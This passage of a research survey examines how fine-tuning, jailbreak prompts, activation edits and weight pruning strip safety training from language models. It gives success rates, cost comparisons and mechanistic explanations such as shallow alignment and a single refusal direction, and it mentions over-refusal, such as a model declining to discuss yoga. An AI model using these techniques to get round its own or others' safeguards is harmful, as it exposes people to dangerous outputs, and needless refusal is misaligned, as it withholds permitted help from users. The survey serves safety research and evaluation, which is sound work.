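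The team also trained the models on a larger set of harmful requests, but this added little over training on a single request. The attack success rate multiplied by the share of ability retained averaged 81% with the larger set and 79% with the single request. Similarly, in 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples had hardly more effect than fine-tuning it on ten.

The effects of training on one kind of harm don't always spread to others. The Microsoft team applied the same technique to a safety-trained image generator, using only requests for sexual content. On sexual test requests, the share of sexual images rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently. The researchers suggest that a text model can already write most harmful answers once it stops refusing, whereas an image generator may have to learn to draw things it has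 rarely seen.

In a post about the work, Microsoft wrote that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. This is compatible with the results, since most users of a deployed product can't retrain it. Microsoft advises teams to repeat safety tests, alongside their usual capability tests, when they adapt a model.

### Damage and repair with different training objectives

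A training objective is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, such as the loss L in the first section. Zhang and colleagues compared several objectives on the same harmful data and then tried to repair the models they had damaged. Their dataset had 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They tested the models on 1,900 other questions and counted a reply as unsafe if at least two of three judge models labeled it unsafe. On a sample of 200 replies, the automatic label matched a human's 84% of the time.

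In the table, LoRA and full fine-tuning both train the model to imitate the harmful answers. DPO and ORPO are forms of preference training, here with the harmful answer marked as the preferred one.

| Unsafe replies | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 74% | 74% | 41% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 78% | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| GLM-4 9B | 25% | 75% | 80% | 43% | 69% |
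| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 9% | 51% | 23% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ORPO is the most effective objective for removing safety training, with an average of 75% unsafe replies. But its lead comes entirely from Gemma 2. Over the other three models, ORPO averages 74%, LoRA 76% and full fine-tuning 78%. The table clearly shows that DPO was much weaker than the other methods on those three models, and that only ORPO and, to some extent, full fine-tuning removed Gemma 2's safety training.

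The difference between DPO and ORPO has a plausible explanation. DPO rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with where the model started. The model can go a long way toward this by making the refusal less likely, without learning to write the harmful answer. ORPO adds a second term to the loss:

L(ORPO) = L(imitation) + λ L(preference)

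The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. The second, weighted by λ, compares the odds, p / (1 − p), that the model gives to each answer. Training therefore pushes the model away from the refusal and toward the preferred answer at the same time. Zhang and colleagues examined intermediate stages of Gemma 2's computation for one harmful question and found that DPO had turned the refusal into hesitation, while ORPO had replaced it with harmful content.

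Gemma 2's resistance shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model. It gave unsafe replies to 9% of questions after training with LoRA, but the Microsoft team's reinforcement learning raised its rate on SORRY-Bench to 83.9%. Zhang and colleagues used the default settings of standard training software, and a determined attacker would try others. The remaining models showed little resistance. Training them with LoRA on only 13 harmful examples, one per category, substantially increased their unsafe replies.

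The choice of training data influenced which harms the altered models would help with. Before training, the models differed in which subjects they handled safely. Afterward, all the successfully altered models had much the same pattern, with high rates of unsafe replies on malware, fraud and physical harm and low rates on legal and health advice. A different dataset produced a different pattern. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the 100 examples from *Shadow Alignment*, an average of 44% of replies were unsafe across all models and the six main training methods, compared with 52% for their own 390 examples. Again, only ORPO had much effect on Gemma 2.

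Most of these changes reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Average accuracy on four standard tests was 74.7% before training, 73.6% after ORPO and 68.5% after LoRA. Part of the drop after LoRA occurred because Llama 3.1 stopped giving answers in the required format, and such answers count as wrong.

#### Repairing the models

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the damaged versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 to be safe. They drew 950 and 500 examples from two public collections of human preferences about safety. The larger set, which also covered more subjects, worked better. DPO was generally the most effective method for repairing the damage, though it had been weak at causing it. It did less well on models damaged with LoRA or a close variant, and it reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. The researchers think DPO repairs safety better because it teaches a model to compare safer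 and less safe replies, whereas training by imitation tends to make a model copy the wording of the examples.

Training meant to repair a model's safety could also reduce it. Gemma 2 stayed mostly safe after training on harmful data with LoRA and several other methods. Repairing these versions with LoRA or ORPO, on data that favored safety, made them give more unsafe replies than before. A company that applies safety training to every outside model as a precaution could therefore make a well-protected one less safe.

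The researchers put Llama 3.1 through five rounds each of safety damage and repair, using ORPO throughout. Over the rounds, the damage became less effective and the repairs less complete, while general ability declined modestly. With the smaller repair dataset, the first repair reduced unsafe replies only from 74% to 63%, and in later rounds the rate stayed near 77% after both damage and repair. Even training on the original 390 examples with the preferred and rejected answers swapped did not return the model to its starting point. Each round changed the weights further without removing the earlier changes.

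Anyone who has kept the original weights can go back to them instead of repairing the fine-tuned model. Repair matters to people who receive a model from someone else and don't know how it has been trained since. The experiments suggest that safety is easier to remove than to restore, at least when each is done with a few hundred examples.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The 2023 results for Alpaca and Dolly implied that almost any fine-tuning makes a model somewhat less safe, but newer results are less uniform. Ordinary harmless data did almost no damage in a test by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained two Llama models and a Qwen model on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, then tested them on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A judge rated the replies from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit harmful help. The average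 ratings after training were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00. The model rated 1.13, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, had started at 1.01.

This experiment differs from the 2023 one in its models, version of the data and judge, among other things, and no one has varied these one at a time. The obedient-persona data from 2023 also had little effect on the newer models, with average ratings between 1.00 and 1.26 on AdvBench.

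Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. Wang and colleagues build on an earlier study in which He and colleagues searched ordinary datasets for harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, either in how the model represents them or in how they would change its weights. Training on those examples weakened refusals. Wang and colleagues repeated this with 100 examples selected from Alpaca. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1's average rating was 2.24 after training on the selected examples, compared with 1.69 after ordinary ones. The Qwen model hardly changed.

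#### When unlearning a refusal spreads

Wang and colleagues propose examining how training would change the model's behavior, as well as what the data contain. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program because the question sounds violent. Training it to give a normal, helpful answer is harmless in itself, but it moves the model from refusing to complying, as harmful fine-tuning also does. The model may learn only that this kind of question is fine, or it may become less likely to refuse in general.

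To find out which happens, they made harmless requests look suspicious enough that Llama 3.1 often refused them, then trained the model on the original harmless answers. They varied how often the model initially refused the requests and whether the suspicious feature always appeared in the same place. After training, they measured how many AdvBench requests the model answered.

| Suspicious feature in the harmless requests | Refused before training | Harmful requests answered after training |
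|---|---|---|
| Strong, always in the same place | 94% | 5% |
| Strong, in varying places | 91% | 69% |
| Weak, in varying places | 33% | 11% |

The model initially refused requests in the first two versions at nearly the same rate, and both versions used the same harmless answers, yet the second did far more damage. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. If the suspicious feature always appears in the same position, the model can learn to ignore it there and otherwise keep refusing as before. If the position varies, no such simple rule fits the examples, and the model learns to refuse less. The third version offers no shortcut either, but the model had seldom refused its requests, so there was little refusal for training to undo. On this account, harmless data weakens safety when training requires a large shift from refusing to complying and no surface feature of the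 requests allows the model to keep that shift narrow.

The percentages in the last column overstate the harm because they include every reply that lacks a stock refusal phrase. Wang and colleagues therefore also used their judge in a larger experiment, in which they reworded whole requests so that no fixed feature stood out.

| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data the model was inclined to refuse | Openly harmful data |
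|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Fine-tuning on the reworded harmless data raised the average harm rating on AdvBench by roughly a third to a half as much as fine-tuning on openly harmful data did, although a safety classifier flagged none of the requests or answers in the reworded data as harmful. Llama 3.1 refused 3.5% of ordinary requests after fine-tuning, compared with 3.0% before, so the model hadn't simply broken down.

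A further experiment varied only the size of the shift. The researchers made four sets of 100 requests from the same sources with the same answers, worded so that Llama 3.1 initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of them. After training, the average harm ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The researchers also diluted 1,000 of the reworded examples with up to 2,000 examples of dialogue summaries or school mathematics, which lowered the rating from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43, depending on the mixture.

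This may help explain why ordinary data had so little effect on the newer models. A model that already answers nearly every request in Alpaca has almost no refusals to unlearn when fine-tuned on it. An older model that refused more of those requests would have had more to unlearn, but Wang and colleagues did not test the 2023 models, so this is a guess.

It also suggests that honest customers should be most careful when they fine-tune a model to refuse less. A hospital might do this because the model keeps refusing reasonable questions about overdoses, or a security company because it won't discuss malware. Their data would be harmless, but it would train the model to answer questions it used to refuse. The model might learn a narrow rule about medicine or malware, or it might start refusing less on other subjects. Wang and colleagues can't yet tell in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut,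 so the customer would have to test the model afterward on subjects well outside the training data.

### Which findings survive the measurement problems

Fraser and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that safety scores after fine-tuning can vary a good deal with seemingly trivial choices, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run). Someone who repeats a published experiment with a different seed may get a noticeably different model, so a single percentage can make the results look more stable than they are.

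Wang and colleagues used one random seed for each version in the shortcut experiment and in the experiment with four levels of refusal, and they warn against drawing conclusions from small differences. System prompts also affect the results. In the work by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate before fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 5.5% because each experiment used its own system prompt. They kept the prompt the same before and after training, so the comparison within each experiment is fair, but comparing the "before" figure from one experiment with the "after" figure from another would be misleading.

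The number of test requests also limits how precisely these rates are known. A rate p measured on n requests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 330 requests is about 1.3 percentage points at 5.5% and 2.6 points at 31.8%. GPT-3.5's rise from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca is far too large to come from the choice of test requests. Adding 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca gave rates of 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, and differences this small could come from that choice alone. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty that the formula doesn't include.

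The effect of harmful fine-tuning is well established. Researchers have seen it in about twenty models, using different datasets, training objectives and judges, and the changes are often 50 points or more, too large to be explained by differences in random seeds or prompts. But most of these models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, and the exceptions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

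Claims about which method does the most damage are much weaker. ORPO's overall lead depends on one model, and a method that looks ineffective at its default settings might work well at others. Claims that a particular model, such as Gemma 2, is resistant are similarly weak.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The size of the effect depends on the model and the data, so the effect of Alpaca on GPT-3.5 in 2023 can't be used to predict what a customer's fine-tuning would do today. The findings on the two conditions under which unlearning one refusal spreads to others are promising but need repeating, because the contrast between 5% and 69%, though large, comes from single runs on one model. The broader result, that harmless data which models are inclined to refuse weakens refusals more than ordinary data does, is better supported, since it held for all three models on three sets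 of harmful requests.

The table brings together the main results. The measures differ between studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | Training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | Replies with the top harm rating | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | Replies with the top harm rating | 0.3% | 80.0% |
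| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 obedient-persona examples | Replies with the top harm rating, persona text included | 0% | 87.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | Replies with the top harm rating | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 1 request, with a reward for harmful replies | SORRY-Bench requests answered | 13.2% | 93.0% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 1 request, with a reward for harmful replies | SORRY-Bench requests answered | 11.4% | 83.9% |
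| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 390 harmful examples, LoRA | Unsafe replies, majority of three judges | 35% | 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 390 harmful examples, LoRA | Unsafe replies, majority of three judges | 2% | 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 390 harmful examples, ORPO | Unsafe replies, majority of three judges | 2% | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 ordinary harmless examples | Average harm rating, 1 to 5 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
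| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 harmless examples the model was inclined to refuse | Average harm rating, 1 to 5 | 1.01 | 2.82 |

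## Studies that test the same model by both routes

The prompting results so far come mostly from large commercial models and the fine-tuning results mostly from small open-weight ones, so differences between the models may partly explain the gap in results. Hossain and colleagues note that popular jailbreak benchmarks leave out changes to the weights, which leaves few models with comparable scores for both routes. A few studies avoid the problem by attacking the same model both ways and scoring the results with the same test.

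### Eleven attacks on versions of one model

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 74 versions of the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Sixty-five had been trained to unlearn biology that could help someone make a weapon. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model rather than teach the model to withhold it. The researchers measured knowledge of this biology with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the other nine versions, eight were meant to refuse harmful requests and one was trained to comply with everything.

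Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Two used the model's gradients to search for effective strings of text, two searched without gradients, and one was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The other six attacks changed the model itself. Two altered its activations, one deleted its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it. One of the fine-tuning attacks used only harmless general text.

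The table gives accuracy on the biology test for the original model and for four of the eight unlearning methods.

| Version of Llama 3 | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
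| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For each of the eight methods, the best prompt recovered between 1 and 14 percentage points. The best tampering attack recovered at least 31 points for every method except Tamper Attack Resistance, and the model trained with that method could barely hold a conversation. For six of the methods, a single weight update on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points. One update on harmless text is very unlikely to have taught the models the hazardous material, so most of that material must still have been in the weights.

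On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of the two main fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. Colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack the institute has not published, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. These counts make the evidence look broader than it is, because 64 of the models are snapshots from eight training runs and all 65 derive from one original model.

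The results for the nine other models are more relevant to refusals. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight models that were meant to refuse, but not on the ninth, which had no refusals to remove. The researchers also tried Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, and fine-tuning did not generally beat it. The five standard prompt attacks were at a disadvantage because each relied on a single text that had to work for any request, whereas Cascade could adapt to the model's replies.

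#### Whether one route predicts the other

Che and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could use tampering, such as fine-tuning, to estimate how a model would fare against prompts that nobody has invented yet. Engineers test a bridge by loading it with more weight than they expect it to carry, and fine-tuning might similarly test a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts.

Harmful fine-tuning usually did at least as much damage as the prompts, so its results give a rough upper bound on the damage from prompting. This is only an observed pattern, and the Cascade results are an exception. Harmful fine-tuning was less useful for prediction, because a model that gave way quickly to it didn't reliably give way to prompts. Milder kinds of tampering, such as altering activations or fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the prompt results more closely. Adding tampering results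 to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack modestly improved the correlation between forecast and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83, but nine refusal models were too few to show whether the gain holds for refusals.

### The strongest models that customers could fine-tune

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. These were the most capable models that the three companies let customers fine-tune. The study scored the answers with StrongREJECT, where 1 is the worst score.

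Several strong published jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The most effective kind of fine-tuning scored 0.8 or more. Three of the four OpenAI models checked kept their general knowledge after this fine-tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some.

The fine-tuning that did this well combined the two routes by training the model to comply with a particular jailbreak, which the researchers then used in the test. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples without this step scored only about 0.35, which is not clearly better than the strong prompts. So the study is good evidence that an attacker who can both fine-tune and prompt is much more successful than one who can only prompt. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning alone has this advantage, at least through a service that screens its customers' data.

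The jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning. If this pattern holds, a company could use prompts to look for weaknesses with little effort, then train against the ones likely to matter most in fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues warn that they have few data points, especially for prompts that were effective on their own.

They also found that several newer models were more vulnerable to fine-tuning than older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Resistance to prompting, however, appears to have improved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, reports that recent models generally resist jailbreaks better than older ones, though attacks still succeeded up to 63% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model. The two studies used different models, so they can't show that the gap between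 resistance to prompting and resistance to fine-tuning is widening for any one model. But a developer who tested only prompts might see steady progress while vulnerability to fine-tuning stayed the same or grew.

### What a harmful answer costs

Success rates leave out how the costs add up, since jailbreaking takes effort for each request while fine-tuning takes it mainly once.

Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of tries and a fine-tuned model answers 90% of plain harmful requests. Getting 100 harmful answers would take about 5,000 tries with the jailbreak (100 / 0.02) and 111 with the fine-tuned model (100 / 0.90), or about 45 times as many tries with the jailbreak.

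The training run also costs something, so fine-tuning pays off only above a certain number of answers. If a run costs F, each try costs c, and the success rates are p for the jailbreak and q for the fine-tuned model, then N answers cost Nc/p by jailbreak and F + Nc/q by fine-tuning. The two are equal when

N = F / [c(1/p − 1/q)].

Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 on average for each job on a commercial fine-tuning service. The last column below uses that figure and assumes one cent per try.

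| Jailbreak success per try | Tries for 100 answers | Ratio to fine-tuned model (111 tries) | Answers at which fine-tuning becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50,000 | 450 | 10 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 45 | 102 |
| 8.5% | 1,176 | 11 | 469 |
| 45% | 222 | 2 | 4,500 |
| 63% | 159 | 1.4 | 10,500 |

Apart from the 2%, these rates are close to published ones, though the published tests used different requests and judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) confirmed success rates at or below 0.2% for jailbreaks built from fixed templates. The 8.5% is GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found negligible rates for Claude models and about 45% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The 63% is the highest figure in *SoK*. A person who wants a handful of harmful answers has little reason to fine-tune a model with a rate like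 the last two.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but attackers learn which prompts work. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 tries to find a jailbreak that then works 60% of the time. Getting 100 answers with it takes about 167 more tries, for a total of about 1,170 instead of 5,000. If the company blocks that jailbreak after ten answers, the attacker has to search for another. The size of fine-tuning's advantage therefore depends on how quickly the company notices and responds.

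#### Answers of unequal quality

An answer obtained by jailbreak may also be worse than one from a fine-tuned model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this with questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, got past the refusals in eight ways, and checked whether the answers were right. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

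jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy.

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets past its refusals. It counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect the result. One method, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only a little, as did filling the prompt with many examples of compliance, although that second method often failed to get an answer. In one case, a jailbroken model gave detailed reasoning for a word problem but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

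If a jailbreak that works 2% of the time also cut accuracy by 92%, getting 100 correct answers would take 62,500 tries rather than 5,000, even from a model that would otherwise always be right. The refusals in this experiment were artificial, and training a model to refuse school mathematics questions may be easier to undo than a developer's full safety training. This matters less for comparing answer quality, since all the methods were tested on the same questions.

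### Whether unequal access makes the comparison unfair

An obvious objection is that fine-tuning breaks safety training more often than prompting does because it lets the attacker do more. If so, its higher success rate is weak evidence of how robust the training is.

The experiments by Che and colleagues partly answer this. Two of their prompt attacks used gradients, which an attacker can calculate only with access to the weights, so those attackers could read the whole model but not change it. These attacks also used far more computation than fine-tuning. The gradient searches ran the model between 2,560 and 25,600 times, while the researchers count 1 to 16 runs in each direction, forward and backward, for fine-tuning (some of the jobs they list took up to 50). The amount of work in a run varies, but not enough to account for the difference. Being able to change the weights wasn't sufficient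 either, since fine-tuning on general text unrelated to biology had much less effect than the two main fine-tuning attacks.

Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights also needs to measure the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, because release lets everyone fine-tune the model. The paired results estimate how much more fine-tuning can undo than prompting. A company that hosts its model can instead withdraw fine-tuning access. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, customers who hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model lost the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs in July 2026, and the remaining customers will lose it in January 2027. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer who quoted the company's notice complained that the change hurts the main appeal of its services. Once the service closes, outsiders will be able to attack OpenAI's hosted models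 only through prompts, but the weights will be no more resistant to fine-tuning.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Strong jailbreaks weaken the claim more than unequal access does. Cascade kept up with fine-tuning on the refusal models, and the loss of quality from jailbreaking is shrinking on the best commercial models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had not found that larger Llama models lost less. If the newer result is typical of frontier models, an attacker who finds a working jailbreak will have access to nearly all of the model's capabilities.

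Prompts can sometimes reverse the effect of a change to the weights. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained two small models to stop refusing, then prompted them to reflect on safety standards before answering. The study scored harm on a scale from 1 to 5.

| How the refusals were removed | Qwen 2.5 7B, without → with the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with the instruction |
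|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the instruction works much better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. That is true of Qwen, but on Llama the supervised version improved slightly more. Either way, whoever removed the refusals will leave the instruction out, so it is useful only to someone who wants them back, such as a company that has unknowingly adopted an altered model.

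The number of tries needed differs between prompting and fine-tuning by several hundredfold for some models and by almost nothing for others. The two routes differ more sharply in how long the damage lasts. A company can block a jailbreak for all its users in one update, and it can delete a customer's fine-tuned model from its own servers, but it can't recall an altered copy of weights that someone has downloaded.

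In the paired studies, a short fine-tuning run on small open-weight models elicited at least as much harmful compliance as the best single prompt used for every request, usually with less computation and less loss of quality. On the commercial models of 2025, fine-tuning combined with a jailbreak elicited much more than jailbreaks alone. Neither result covers a skilled attacker who adapts over a long conversation, and none of these studies attacked a 2026 frontier model by both routes. The developers of those models could do so, since they have the weights and already test their models with the filters off.

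## Why a short training run can undo what conversation cannot

In the 2023 experiments, five weight updates on ten examples made Llama 2 answer half of a set of harmful requests it had almost always refused. Researchers have tried to explain this by studying which words safety training changes in a reply, which parts of the network produce refusals, how safety varies as the weights change, and how much pretraining data there is for each safety example. Their explanations overlap, and none accounts for all the results.

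They share the premise that fine-tuning often removes refusals rather than adding harmful skill, as the ten-example runs suggested. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) makes the same point.

### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

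P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h).

Training can make a harmful answer rare by lowering only the chance that the model starts it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of opening with a compliant word and, once it has done so, a 90% chance of finishing the harmful answer. It gives that answer 0.9% of the time. If the first probability rises to 95% and the second stays at 90%, the model gives the harmful answer 85.5% of the time.

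Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They looked for it by comparing Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT with the base models they came from. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers, one token at a time, and measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

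KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the predictions agree. The invented figures below assume only two possible tokens at each position.

| Position in the reply | Safety-trained model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
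| First token (refuse / comply) | 98% / 2% | 30% / 70% | 1.09 |
| A later token (two ways to continue) | 60% / 40% | 55% / 45% | 0.005 |

In both real models, the divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example replies refuse at once, because nobody would naturally start writing harmful instructions and then refuse to finish. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's own replies open with a refusal, harmful openings rarely occur, so training rarely corrects what follows them.

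Starting a reply with a refusal also greatly reduces harmful answers, even in a model without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When the researchers began its replies with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that text which opens this way seldom goes on to comply.

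#### Why fine-tuning moves the opening most

The fine-tuning loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the desired answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token. In the example above, a compliant first token at 2% adds 3.9 to the loss, and a later token at 60% adds 0.5. The gradient with respect to a desired token's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, has size 1 − p, which is 0.98 for the first token and 0.4 for the later one. Training on harmful answers therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that safety training changed most.

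Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and found that the loss, the gradient and the resulting change in predictions were all largest at the first few token positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested whether fine-tuning does its damage by changing how the model opens its responses. It repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, set much higher for the first five tokens than for later ones. The penalty cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama 2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma. Both models still learned harmless tasks about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, except that Llama 2 scored four points lower on school mathematics. An attacker with open weights can leave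 the penalty out, but the result is good evidence that most of the damage in a standard attack comes from changes to the opening.

The researchers also tried the opposite change, training Llama 2 to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. They then tested both versions by giving each the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original Llama 2 | After the deeper training |
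|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The deeper training also helped against attacks that search for an effective string of text, cutting their success rate on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. It helped only slightly against fine-tuning, and harmful data still undid the model's safety training. Shallowness therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may explain why a standard fine-tuning attack needs so few updates, but gradient steps can also change the model's behaviour at the fiftieth token if its resistance depends on that. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, called deep alignment necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

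Newer work suggests that how far into a reply safety training has an effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that introduces the examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply, the staged version suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version, averaged over three models. The standard version also had some effect at those positions, so calling it "only a few tokens deep" is too strong.

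Even a model with shallow safety training may have the information it needs to refuse partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activations at that stage and found that they indicated whether the content was harmful, more clearly as the answer went on. This signal appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the special marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and it was much weaker in the tokens of the answer itself.

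### Refusal depends on a small part of the model

While a model processes a token, its activations at each layer form a list of several thousand numbers. A *direction* is a fixed pattern across that list, and the pattern can be strongly or weakly present. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. They repeated this at many points in the network and kept the difference that affected refusals most while affecting everything else least.

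"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing a chosen direction from a model's activations made it stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model, for example, declined to discuss the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. A small permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as removing the direction, and needs neither gradient training nor examples of harmful answers.

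The finding makes the fine-tuning results less surprising, because if refusals depend on one pattern, training doesn't have to change how the model treats each harmful subject separately. This fits the Microsoft result, in which the effect of training on a single request about misinformation spread to all 44 categories of a benchmark. However, Arditi and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models, so they don't show that fine-tuning works by weakening this pattern. The edit also left some refusals in place in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which still answered far fewer harmful requests with its default system prompt than without it.

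Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for safety in the weights instead of the activations. They scored each weight in two Llama 2 chat models for its importance to refusals and to ordinary tasks, and found that about 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but little for ordinary tasks. They also broke each weight matrix into simple components and found that about 2.5% of the components were critical in the same sense. Removing either set raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% and left most general ability intact.

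The study counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which can overstate harm. "Sparse" is also relative here, since 3% of 7 billion weights is still about 200 million.

In the same study, Wei and colleagues froze the critical weights during fine-tuning. This helped only against minor changes, and stronger fine-tuning still removed the refusals. They suggest that training builds new pathways around the frozen weights, though nobody has traced such a pathway in these experiments. The result does rule out the simple account that fine-tuning works just by breaking a small safety component.

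#### More than one direction

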